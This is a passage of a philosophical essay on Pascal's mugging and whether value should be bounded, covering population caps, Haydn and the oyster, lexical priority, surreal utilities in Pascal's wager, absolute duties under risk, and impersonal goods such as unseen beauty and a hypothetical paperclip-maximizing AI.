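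A giant mind might contain more happiness because it has many parts, each about as conscious as a human being. In that case, a defender of a cap can count the parts as she would count persons, and the cap applies to the giant mind just as it does to a happy crowd. This answer fails if a single, undivided experience can become more intense without limit.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the way we compare different people's desires could put a ceiling on the value of one life. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand doesn't change its choices, so we can't tell from its choices alone that it wants things a thousand times more than we do. We could give every agent an equal say by setting its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Then no one could be a utility monster through the strength of their preferences, and a population cap would bound the total.

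Shulman and Bostrom object that methods giving every agent an equal say may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and that these methods ignore the emotions we usually use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Setting each agent's best outcome at 1 also doesn't work for agents who have no best outcome, such as Bostrom's Pascal, who always wants more happy days.

To settle whether intensity has a ceiling, we would need a way to measure pleasure that doesn't depend on choices between gambles, and a theory of consciousness that tells us how the best possible experience changes with a mind's size and structure. We have no accepted version of either. Studies of human pleasure could at most find the ceiling for humans.

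### Haydn and the oyster

The standard example for duration comes from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), he compared a million years of rich human life with the life of an oyster-like creature that is barely conscious and feels only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that if the creature lived long enough, its life would be better than the human one, and eventually a million times better.

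In Roger Crisp's 1997 retelling of the story, quoted on BLTC Research's web page *Haydn and the Oyster*, a soul in heaven must choose between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful and popular and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster that feels only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. Nobody wants the oyster's life, so the angel in charge offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

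If the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years, the soul should accept. Suppose each of Haydn's years is worth 1,000 units and each of the oyster's 0.001. Haydn's life is then worth 77,000 units, and the oyster's overtakes it after 77 million years. The online post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* accepts this result and calls the oyster's life better "by orders of magnitude", but many people would still choose to be Haydn.

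Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, sets out four ways to justify that choice. The oyster may have no lasting self whose pleasures could add up. Its pleasure may stop being good for it after some time. Each extra year may add less than the last, so the total approaches a limit. Kraut prefers the fourth, that some human goods are of a higher order than the oyster's pleasure and outweigh any amount of it.

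Choosing Haydn's life over the oyster's is weaker evidence for a limit on the value of duration than it may seem, because Haydn's life is also far better at every moment. A person could believe that no length of oyster life is as good as Haydn's 77 years, and also that each additional year of a life like Haydn's would be worth as much as the one before. She would still give up a great deal for a tiny chance of enough such years. Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal happy days, rather than drowsy ones like the oyster's. Kraut supposes that human goods keep their value, but he has a normal lifespan in mind, so it remains open whether they would keep it after a million years.

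### Very long lives for people who already exist

Person-affecting views seem to remove the largest payoffs from ethics. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that our supercluster of galaxies could support around 10³⁸ human minds at once. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and with technology that researchers have already outlined, each could power a computer that performs 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. On a person-affecting view, it is no loss if those people never exist. If people alive today have no real chance of using these resources, each would lose perhaps 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, a harm that Bostrom compares to poverty, hunger and disease.

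But the same resources might go to people who are alive today. Divided among eight billion people, they come to about 10²⁸ brains' worth of computing power each. Bostrom suggests that advanced technology could let existing people live for "perhaps billions of subjective years" with greatly expanded abilities. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetimes below about 1%. If that meant a 1% chance of a billion extra years for each person alive today, each would gain 10 million years in expectation, 250,000 times the 40 years they would otherwise lose to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom similarly observe that running a digital mind faster can benefit someone who already exists, so it matters even to those who care only about existing people.

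A more cautious calculation appears in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when existing people should want superintelligent AI if it might either kill everyone or cure aging. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, their annual risk of death could stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that everyone dies immediately, building it at once raises life expectancy when

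(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever x is below about 97%. If the prize were only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it were a billion years, people should accept any chance of survival above one in 25 million.

Bostrom doesn't take that last step. He leaves out ways of living far longer, such as transferring a mind to a computer, and he says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Still, his formula shows how a person-affecting view can favor a gamble with a tiny chance of success if years of life add up without limit.

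### Do extra years lose value?

The natural reply is that the years don't add up in this way, because each extra year is worth less than the one before. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom accepts that extra money has diminishing value, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But he sees no clear reason why the value of extra years of healthy life must also decline sharply.

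Declining value would in any case not be enough. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses two formulas that health economists have fitted to people's preferences about how long they live. He applies them to years adjusted for quality and discounted for time, but a simpler version uses x good years:

Power: u(x) = x^0.74 / 0.74

Exponential: u(x) = (1 − e^(−0.004x)) / 0.004

Both formulas make each year worth less than the last, but only the exponential formula has a ceiling, which is 250. Suppose a woman with 40 good years left can stake them all on a chance of a longer life. With the power formula, she will accept a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ if the prize is more than about 7.5 × 10²¹ years. With the exponential formula, her 40 years are worth about 37 units, so she refuses any chance below about 15%, whatever the prize. Like anyone who puts a ceiling on value, she must also refuse some of the devil's trades.

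Bostrom reports that power formulas usually fit the data better, which slightly favors the mugger. But the data come from preferences about human lifespans, so they don't show what a year is worth after the first trillion, and the two formulas differ most at lengths of life no one has experienced.

Discounting future years would also limit how much value a long life can hold. At 3% a year, an endless life at a constant level of happiness is worth about 33 years of that happiness now. But a fast digital mind could fit a million years of experience into one calendar year, before the discount had much effect. A defender of discounting could discount by subjective time instead, but would then need to explain why pain matters less merely because it comes later.

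Others think that a full human life lasts about seventy years and that living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and suspects that it confuses having lived many years with the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that a year can matter a great deal to people well past seventy, but we can't infer from it how much a year would matter to someone who has already lived for a billion years.

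A better argument for a limit on a life's value is Bernard Williams's suggestion that a long enough life would run out of things worth doing. A mind of fixed size has only finitely many states, so it must repeat itself if it lives long enough. If repetitions add little or nothing, the value of its life has a limit. But a mind that forgets could hear a Haydn symphony again and again as if for the first time, and might enjoy it as much each time.

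Whether a longer life can keep adding value then depends on whether repetition is bad in itself or only because it bores us. Suppose someone lives through an excellent decade, loses all memory of it, and lives through the same decade again. If the second decade is as good for her as the first, repetition gives us no reason to cap the value a longer life can have. If the second decade adds nothing, a mugger who offers unlimited value through a longer life has to offer a mind that keeps growing, so that its experiences don't just repeat.

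### Is a very long life still one life?

A person who forgets this much may also lose the psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, that link one year of life to the next. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that such connections are what matters in survival, and that they can be stronger or weaker. A man who lives for a billion years may eventually remember nothing of his first century and share none of its aims. Kraut's oyster has one good now and another later, but "not more good over time", because it has no idea of itself as something that lasts. One could say the same of distant parts of a human life, and count them as separate persons under the cap.

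This changes the results enormously. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a happy century with a welfare of 1, and a stranger offers each of them ten million more equally good centuries. If each of them remains one person, average welfare rises to about 10 million and the value of the world rises from 1,000 to about 10¹⁰. If we count each century as a separate person, the average stays at 1 and the extra centuries add less than 0.05 to the value of the world, because g was already close to its ceiling.

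The reply has a similar effect on Bostrom's argument about existing people if we accept a person-affecting view. Someone living a billion years from now with no psychological connection to anyone alive today looks much like a new person, and on this view a new person's happiness gives us no reason to create her.

But if we counted each decade of a life as a separate person, saving a 20-year-old would only add a few more "persons" to a crowded world, and the cap would make this almost worthless. The cap seemed tolerable partly because it reduced the value of creating people while counting the welfare of each existing person in full. To keep that advantage, its defender has to treat an ordinary lifetime as one life and count a new one only when the connections have largely gone. Since they fade gradually, any exact boundary would be arbitrary.

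She could avoid boundaries by weighting each future year by its connection to the present. If the connection halved every century, an endless happy life would be worth about 144 fully weighted years. But if the weight after t centuries were 1/(1 + t), the total would rise without limit as the life got longer, although a billion years would count for only about 1,600 fully weighted years.

A mugger can also promise that the connections won't fade. He might offer a mind that keeps all its memories and aims while it grows large enough to have new experiences. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human psyche could destroy personal identity, so this may be hard to do for someone who already exists, but it doesn't seem impossible in principle.

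The reply is harder to believe when the mugger threatens pain. In another of Williams's thought experiments, you learn that someone will torture you tomorrow after erasing your memories. Most people would still be afraid. If that fear is reasonable, suffering in the distant future can be yours without any psychological connection to you now, and a threat to torture you for 3↑↑↑3 years is a threat to one person.

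The dispute therefore depends on what matters in survival. Cases like Williams's support the view that being the same person matters even when all psychological connection has gone. Cases in which one person divides into two count against it, since each could remember the original's life and share her aims, though they can't both be identical to her. An argument that explained away our reaction to one of these kinds of case would do more to settle the dispute than any discovery about memory, because psychology and engineering could tell us only how long the connections can last.

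### What physics can rule out

Perhaps a mugger can't deliver a life of unlimited length or intensity, because there is only so much matter and energy to make it from. Bostrom's estimates suggest a rough limit. If our supercluster ran 10³⁸ human minds for three billion years, it would produce about 3 × 10⁴⁷ years of experience. Suppose, generously, that one person could have all of it. Though finite, this limit does little to prevent fanaticism, because someone who values every year equally would still give up 40 years of life for any chance of that prize better than about 1.3 in 10⁴⁶.

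She can't be certain of the limit either. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 10¹² that current physics is wrong in a way that allows lives of any length. Suppose that, if so, there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the stranger will keep his promise. He then has one chance in 10³² of delivering, and if he promises 10⁴⁰ happy years, his offer is worth

10⁻³² × 10⁴⁰ = 10⁸ years

Better evidence for the limit would reduce the first probability, perhaps to one in 10²⁰, but he could offset this by adding eight zeros to his promise. He could do the same with intensity. He may also say that he is simulating our universe from outside it, in which case we can infer little about what he can do from our measurements of stars and energy.

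A leverage penalty that counts causal nodes makes longer lives less likely in proportion to their length, but physics alone doesn't provide a rule like this. A life of 10⁴⁰ years is impossible if our physical theories are correct, but we can't use those theories to work out how much less likely a life of 10⁵⁰ years is than one of 10⁴⁰ years if they are mistaken.

A proof that usable energy must run out would still be a good reason to ignore most promises of this kind, though it wouldn't change what an agent prefers when the odds are given.

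## Lexical and infinite values

A mugger needs large numbers only if each unit of what he offers has limited value. Kraut's preferred reason for choosing Haydn's life over the oyster's was that some human goods outweigh any amount of mild pleasure. If Kraut is right, limits on persons, years and intensity would make no difference, because a mugger could offer one person a single such good of ordinary length and intensity.

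Huemer (2010) collects several views of this kind in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. John Stuart Mill, on the usual reading, ranked intellectual pleasures above any quantity of bodily ones. Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music. Cardinal Newman thought that a single minor sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

### Value as an ordered pair

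We can represent a lexically superior good by writing the value of an outcome as a pair (h, l), where h is the amount of the higher good and l the amount of the lower. We rank outcomes by h and use l only to break ties, as a dictionary orders two-letter words. For a gamble, we calculate the expected amount of each good separately.

Suppose the higher good is a masterpiece and the lower good is years of mild pleasure. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of a masterpiece has the value (10⁻³⁰, 0), and a guaranteed 10¹⁰⁰ years of mild pleasure has the value (0, 10¹⁰⁰), so the tiny chance is better. If the chance of a masterpiece is already one half, raising it by 10⁻³⁰ is also worth more than any number of years of mild pleasure.

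A population cap might stop the second entry from rising above 1,000, but the masterpiece would still win, because the size of the second entry never mattered. Limiting the first entry doesn't help either. Even if one masterpiece were the most that any world could contain, a chance p of it would have a first entry of p, which is above zero. A leverage penalty that counts persons has no crowd to count. (Ignoring tiny probabilities would stop this long shot, as it stops others.)

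This is more extreme than ordinary fanaticism in that one masterpiece is enough at any probability, whereas an ordinary fanatic wants a larger payoff as the probability falls. The lower good also loses nearly all its practical importance, because it only breaks ties, which are very rare. Huemer points out that with enough training and pay, almost anyone has some minute chance of producing a masterpiece. On this view, all charitable money should therefore go to art, and governments should pay for roads and police only as far as artists need them.

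### Why no single utility function fits

These preferences violate the Continuity axiom. Let A be a masterpiece, B a pleasant year and C nothing. Under Continuity, a gamble with a small enough chance of A, and C otherwise, is worse than B. But every such gamble with a chance p > 0 of A has the value (p, 0), which is better than B's value of (0, 1).

No real-valued utility function can produce this result. If A, B and C have utilities a > b > c, the gamble is worse than B whenever

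p < (b − c) / (a − c)

and there is always such a p above zero. With utilities of 10¹², 1 and 0, for example, a chance of one in 10¹³ is worth only 0.1.

Lehmann shows the same thing with another example. The pair (1, 10) ranks between (0, 0) and (2, 0), so if utilities were real numbers, some gamble between (0, 0) and (2, 0) would be exactly as good as (1, 10). But a gamble with an even chance of (2, 0) is worth (1, 0), which is worse than (1, 10), and a gamble with any higher chance is better than (1, 10). Lehmann also notes that lexical orderings satisfy Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their ranking.

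Someone with lexical preferences can therefore accept the rest of the standard theory. She rejects Continuity, so the earlier argument that Continuity implies a ceiling on utility does not commit her to a ceiling.

### Pascal's wager and the coin toss

Pascal's wager uses an infinite reward instead of an ordered pair. By wagering for God, Pascal meant adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. With f₁, f₂ and f₃ standing for any finite utilities, the choice looks like this:

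| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If the probability that God exists is p, wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against has a finite expected utility. Pascal concludes that anyone who gives God's existence some positive probability should wager for him.

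Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant every premise. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this strategy has the same expected value as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if your lottery ticket wins, or only if you see a meteor tunnel through a mountain.

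You don't need a coin, either. If you go for a beer instead of thinking about God, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for him anyway, so having the beer also has infinite expected utility. Every act is then as good as every other, and there is no point in deliberating.

Infinite losses cause the same trouble. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor who can treat a fatal disease with any of three medicines. Their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death has infinite disutility, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may prescribe any of them.

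A natural repair is to add a rule that breaks ties in favor of the greatest chance of salvation. Hájek replies that Pascal's own argument contains no such rule. That is true, but it doesn't show that we shouldn't add one. He also describes ways of representing salvation that remove the ties, such as ordered pairs. With these, (½p, l) is worse than (p, l) however much earthly good we add to the first pair.

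### Surreal utilities

A different repair changes the arithmetic by using surreal numbers. This system, constructed by the mathematician John Conway, includes the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitely small ones. Each surreal number is built from a left set and a right set of earlier numbers and lies between them. Putting 0, 1, 2, 3, … in the left set and nothing in the right set gives ω, which is greater than every whole number. The same method gives ω − 1, ω/2 and 1/ω. The last of these is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

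Unlike ∞, these numbers obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω/2 is smaller than ω. If salvation has a utility of ω, a coin toss for it is worth about half as much as wagering outright, and the beer is worth far less. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, also consider three coin tosses that pay ω on heads. If tails pays 10,000, nothing or −10,000, their values are

½ω + 5,000 > ½ω > ½ω − 5,000

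as they should be, whereas with ∞ all three would be equal. Bartha gets the same ranking of the pure and mixed wagers in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) by using relative utilities.

Chen and Rubio weaken the Continuity axiom to allow infinitely small probabilities. They prove that an agent who chooses among finitely many gambles has a surreal utility function if her preferences satisfy this axiom and the other usual ones. Infinite rewards are therefore coherent, but the agent is just as willing to gamble on tiny probabilities. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a reward with infinite value ω is worth 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × ω, which is greater than every finite number.

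If the probability is infinitely small, though, she may decline. A 1/ω chance of salvation is worth (1/ω) × ω = 1 unit, so she should turn it down for anything worth more. With ordered pairs she could not turn it down, because even an infinitely small first entry outweighs the second. The probability might be this low because there are infinitely many possible gods and no evidence favors any of them. But a mugger can promise a reward of ω², and a 1/ω chance of that is worth ω.

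Hájek thinks surreal numbers are unsuitable for Pascal's purposes because they allow rewards larger than ω, such as ω². Pascal says that whoever wins the wager gains everything, so nothing should be better than salvation. But if salvation is worth ω, a reward of ω² is as many times better than salvation as salvation is than a reward of 1. Pascal needs a reward that nothing could improve, like ∞, but that is worth less when its probability falls, like ω. Neither ∞ nor ω has both features.

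Chen and Rubio answer that we shouldn't take the numbers so seriously. We could give an apple a utility of ω and salvation a utility of ω² without changing any preference, so the existence of a larger number doesn't imply that anything is better than salvation. This seems right, but it leaves open whether there is a best possible good, and a mugger will claim that there isn't.

### More than one god

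The many-gods objection, which goes back to Diderot, is that Pascal considered only one god. Chen and Rubio imagine someone who takes three gods seriously. Zeus saves his followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else. (They call belief in gods like Apollo "Silly Theism", since nobody holds it except as an objection to the wager.) A life without an afterlife is worth 100:

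| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow none | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

If the four possibilities have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, following Zeus is worth 0.1ω + 50 and atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50. The best choice therefore depends on how likely each god is. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager cannot justify religion independently of the evidence.

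This is a good objection to Pascal but does little to prevent fanaticism, because finite goods still don't affect either ranking. Another of their characters, Theresa, gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and each god offers his followers a reward of ω. No sum of money could persuade her to worship Ra, and the same would be true if Odin were more likely by only 10⁻³⁰. Finite goods would matter only if the infinite ones balanced exactly, and we have no more reason to expect an exact balance between gods than between rival muggers.

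If the gods' rewards are infinities of different sizes, it can be better to bet on a less likely god. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, a 10% chance of the largest infinity outweighs a 50% chance of a smaller one, and would at any ordinary probability above zero. An agent who can never be bribed with money can therefore still be swayed by any prophet who promises a larger infinity than his rivals do.

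### Absolute duties under risk

Absolute moral prohibitions raise the same problem without any appeal to heaven. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish even one innocent person, whatever good would come of it. Someone who accepts this must still decide what to do when she isn't sure that the defendant is guilty. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) discusses a skier who is endangering several people's lives, perhaps intentionally. Killing him may be permissible only if he means to endanger them.

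Huemer considers three answers. If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of violating it, courts can never punish anyone. Someone who holds that promises are absolutely binding can hardly do anything, since almost any act might break a promise she has forgotten. If the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. The third answer sets a threshold probability t, above which the prohibition outweighs any benefit and below which a large enough benefit can justify the risk.

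The trouble with thresholds is that several small risks can add up to a large one. Huemer makes the point with Parfit's view about great art. You have $20,000 to give away, and two artists each need $10,000 to continue working. Say that t is 10% and each artist has an independent 9% chance of producing a masterpiece. Taken separately, each grant falls below the threshold, so the money would do more good if it went to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is

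1 − 0.91 × 0.91 = 17%

so supporting both is better than any amount of poverty relief. Each grant is a mistake whether or not you make the other, yet it is right to make both. Prohibitions have the reverse problem, since two acts can each be permissible whether or not you do the other, while doing both is forbidden.

This differs from ordinary cases in which two acts interfere with each other. If cutting either the red or the blue wire would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, then whether you should cut one depends on whether you cut the other. The two artists are not connected in this way.

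One could apply the threshold to a whole series of acts. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is one in 10,000, and the total risk of punishing an innocent person must stay below 10%. The court would reach the limit at its 1,054th conviction and then have to stop, however strong the evidence in the next case. If each juror counts only the risks she took herself, members of the same jury will need different amounts of evidence, depending on whom they have convicted before.

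Applying the threshold to each potential victim avoids this, because no single defendant faces a high risk. But Huemer describes a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more people than it kills. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A 10% threshold forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, since no resident's risk is above 10%.

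Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) defends lexical priorities against such criticisms by giving value several dimensions and allowing people to ignore some small risks. Martin Smith adopts both ideas, but decides which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. These proposals keep some long shots from dominating decisions by letting people ignore the risk, without limiting the value at stake. Any risk that isn't ignored still outweighs every lower good.

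Huemer would rather give up lexical priority. If the certainty of breaking a duty has a finite weight W against an act, a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. Small risks then add up sensibly, but enough mild headaches could outweigh a life.

### Superiority on a bounded scale

Defenders of higher goods can avoid that consequence without using infinities or ordered pairs. Martin Smith argues that a death must have infinite disutility to outweigh any number of headaches, but he assumes that every headache adds the same disutility. If later headaches add less and less, a finite disutility can be enough.

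The same idea works for Haydn and the oyster. Let Haydn's life have a utility of 1, and let y years of the oyster's life have a utility of

y / (y + 10⁹)

The utility of the oyster's life reaches ½ after a billion years and 0.999 after about a trillion, but it never reaches 1, the utility of Haydn's life. Haydn's life for certain is therefore better than an oyster's life of any length. But one chance in 10³⁰ of Haydn's life, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 10⁻³⁰, while a single year as the oyster has a utility of about 10⁻⁹, so the soul should take the year. All the utilities are real numbers, so Continuity holds, and since they have an upper limit, the soul isn't fanatical about gains.

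This works only because both goods lie on one bounded scale. If the oyster's years added up without limit, they would eventually pass 1 and outweigh Haydn's life. If higher goods could add up without limit, one chance in 10³⁰ of 10⁴⁰ lives like Haydn's would be worth 10¹⁰, and tiny probabilities could again dominate our decisions. Putting a separate bound on each entry of an ordered pair doesn't help, as we saw.

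The lower good must also keep some value on the scale. In another of Hájek's versions of the wager, the value of an existence is its average happiness per unit of time over eternity. Salvation at a constant level of happiness scores 1, and every finite life scores 0, however happy or miserable. The scale is bounded, yet any chance of salvation is better than any finite life.

Someone drawn to lexical superiority may object that this version is too weak, because the superiority disappears as soon as there is any doubt. Slightly more than a trillion years as the oyster is worth more than a 99.9% chance of Haydn's life. Huemer complained that a priority which applies only under certainty never applies. But here only an enormous amount of the lower good can outweigh a high chance of the higher one. If an oyster can live for at most a thousand years, its life is worth about a millionth of Haydn's,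 so any chance of Haydn's life above about one in a million is preferable. The higher good therefore keeps a large but finite weight in practice, much as Huemer recommends.

If a second life like Haydn's must also outweigh any amount of oyster pleasure, and the values add up, it must add at least 1 to the total, and so must every later one. Without a limit on the number of such lives, the total has no ceiling. A population cap would impose a ceiling, but later lives would then add less than 1, and enough oyster pleasure would outweigh them.

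The defender can avoid this by letting the value of the lower good depend on how much of the higher good there is. With k lives like Haydn's and y years of oyster pleasure, let utility be

1 − 2⁻ᵏ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ × y / (y + 10⁹)

A world with no such lives then has a utility from 0 up to ½, a world with one from ½ up to ¾, and a world with two from ¾ up to ⅞. No amount of pleasure moves a world into the next band, and no world reaches 1. But once there are ten such lives, another year of pleasure or another life like Haydn's adds only about a thousandth of the utility it would have added at the start. The defender has to accept that additional higher goods matter much less once there are many of them, just as additional people do under a population cap.

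The bands also work only if the higher good comes in whole units. If it can vary continuously, as the beauty of a piece of music perhaps can, each degree needs its own band. We could number any collection of separate bands on a line 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are more degrees than whole numbers, so the line doesn't have room for a band for every degree.

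## Goods that are not part of any person's welfare

Nearly all the payoffs so far have been longer lives, greater pleasures or salvation for people. But a mugger could also promise something valuable that no person receives, and a limit on counting persons would not apply to it. It might benefit nobody, like the beauty of a planet that no one will ever see, or it might benefit a creature that doesn't count as a person, such as a mouse.

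### A beautiful world that nobody sees

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He held that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human life. G. E. Moore quotes this passage in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903) and rejects it. He asks us to imagine two worlds that no one can ever see. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thinks it would be better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one, and that if we could achieve nothing better, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful. He grants that people who enjoyed the beauty would make that world better still, but he thinks the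 mere existence of the beauty would add something even then.

In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, Moore concedes that unseen beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of beauty. But a small value per unit is not a limit on the total. Suppose we add an impersonal term to the capped formula:

V = g(n) × average welfare + b × I

Here I is the amount of some impersonal good and b is the value of each unit of it. If average welfare is 1 and g can't exceed 1,000, the personal term is at most 1,000. Let each beautiful, lifeless planet be worth only a millionth of a unit. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ such planets then has an expected value of

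10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴⁰ = 10,000

so an agent who maximizes expected V would stake everyone's welfare on it.

### Knowledge, achievement and species

Perfectionists value human excellences such as knowledge and difficult achievements for their own sake. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) explains the appeal of this view with Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its users the illusion and the pleasure of any activity they like. Its users have mostly false beliefs about their situation and never achieve their goals. Many people find such a life repellent, which suggests that knowledge and achievement matter apart from pleasure. They may also matter apart from desire, since many philosophers think that plugging in would be bad even for someone who wanted to.

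Knowledge and achievement belong to people, but a ceiling on the value of each life covers them only if it limits more than pleasure. Otherwise, a mugger can promise one physicist unlimited knowledge. Hurka reports that many writers value knowledge more the further it extends across space, time and objects, and the more other knowledge it explains, a standard that sets no maximum.

The defender could instead limit all the good in a life, whether or not we would call it welfare. Hurka (2020) gives her a reason to do so in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, where he argues that ethics doesn't need a separate kind of value for what is good for someone. To call knowledge good for you may only mean that it is good and is a state of you. On that view, a limit that applied only to what is good for people in some separate sense would have no clear boundary.

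The value of a species is harder to count as part of any person's welfare. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft based on joint work with Tarsney, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that art, species and accomplishments seem to have special value just because they exist or happen at all. Michelangelo's original *David* seems to matter more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth. Someone who thinks this about species can value the survival of a species of moss, even though moss has no welfare, and a mugger could then offer to save 10⁴⁰ such species.

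### Animals and simple minds

Sidgwick reports that most utilitarians include animals' pleasure and freedom from pain in the happiness they want to promote. The reason is that if pleasure is good in itself, it is good in a mouse too. But many definitions of "person" require a being to be aware of itself as something that lasts through time, and a mouse may not meet that test. A cap on persons, defined this way, would have the bizarre result that a threat to torture 3↑↑↑↑3 mice would succeed even though the same threat against people would fail.

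The obvious remedy is to widen the cap to all sentient beings. This stops the threat against the mice, but under the capped formulas, adding animals with good lives can then make the world much worse. Suppose that 10,000 people have a welfare of 1 each, so their world has a value of about 1,000. Now add ten million mice with short, pleasant lives worth 0.001 each. Average welfare falls to about 0.002, and the value of the world falls to about 2, even though nobody is worse off and every mouse has a life worth living. Rank discounting has a similar problem, because the mice push the people up to ranks where their welfare hardly counts.

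Separate caps for people and for other animals would avoid this, and the total would still be bounded. But even the widest cap on sentient beings applies only to things that have welfare, so it leaves out Moore's empty world, the moss, and any knowledge whose value isn't part of someone's welfare.

### An agent that counts paperclips

An agent might also care about something that has no moral value. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary artificial intelligence. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes one whose utility rises with the total number of paperclips in existence and depends on nothing else. No definition of "person" affects its choices, because persons don't appear in its utility function. If its utility equals the number of paperclips, it will give up a billion of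 them for a 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰.

It need not be fanatical, though. In an online discussion called *Pascal’s Mugging and One-shot Problems*, one commenter points out that the agent could instead maximize the expected value of

1 − 1/2ᵖ

where p is the number of paperclips. This is Russell's utility function for happy lives with 1 added, so the agent will likewise pay a paperclip only for a chance better than one half, however large the prize. Both agents want as many paperclips as possible, and only the bound makes one of them refuse long shots.

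A leverage penalty is hard to apply to paperclips. Hanson's argument started from the fact that few people can decide the fates of N others. Suppose that a world contains M paperclips and A agents. By the same reasoning, at most 100M/N agents can each decide the fates of N paperclips, so the chance that a randomly chosen agent is one of them is at most

100M / (N × A)

When the things at stake are the agents themselves, M equals A and the limit is 100/N. But ten agents could share a universe of 10⁶⁰ paperclips, and each could control 10⁵⁰. Such influence wouldn't be rare among agents, so an agent would have no reason to think she was unlikely to have it. The same is true of influence over lifeless planets. Yudkowsky's version counts causal nodes, so it covers paperclips and planets, which each contain many events, but an agent who relies on it has to reason as if she might have been an event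 inside a paperclip.

### Must someone appreciate the good?

Many people will agree with Sidgwick that beauty has no value unless someone appreciates it. William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, includes beauty only "in objects contemplated". *The Reified Referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more general claim that a change can't make the world better if no individual gains from it. Moore's example may also be misleading, since it is hard to picture his two worlds without picturing what it would be like to look at them.

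If this reply is correct, the lifeless planets are worthless and a mugger gains nothing by promising them, but he can add an astronomer who appreciates them. Whether that helps him depends on whether appreciation has value itself or is only a condition of the planets' having value. Hurka draws a similar distinction about the theory that getting what we desire is good. On the most common version, the value is in the thing desired, and the desire is only a condition of that value. If appreciation works the same way, one astronomer who surveys 10⁴⁰ beautiful planets gives value to all of them, and the impersonal term is again unlimited. If the value lies in her experience, it belongs to her life, and a ceiling on the value of a life will limit it.

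Moore takes a position between these. He thinks the most valuable things are wholes made up of a beautiful object and someone's response to it. He imagines a person who spends eternity enjoying scenery and company that don't exist, and judges that the same experiences would have much more value if their objects were real. On this view, the value of appreciating something depends on more than how it feels. A ceiling would therefore have to apply to the value of the whole that includes the astronomer's experience, not just to the pleasure of the experience.

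### Does variety set a limit?

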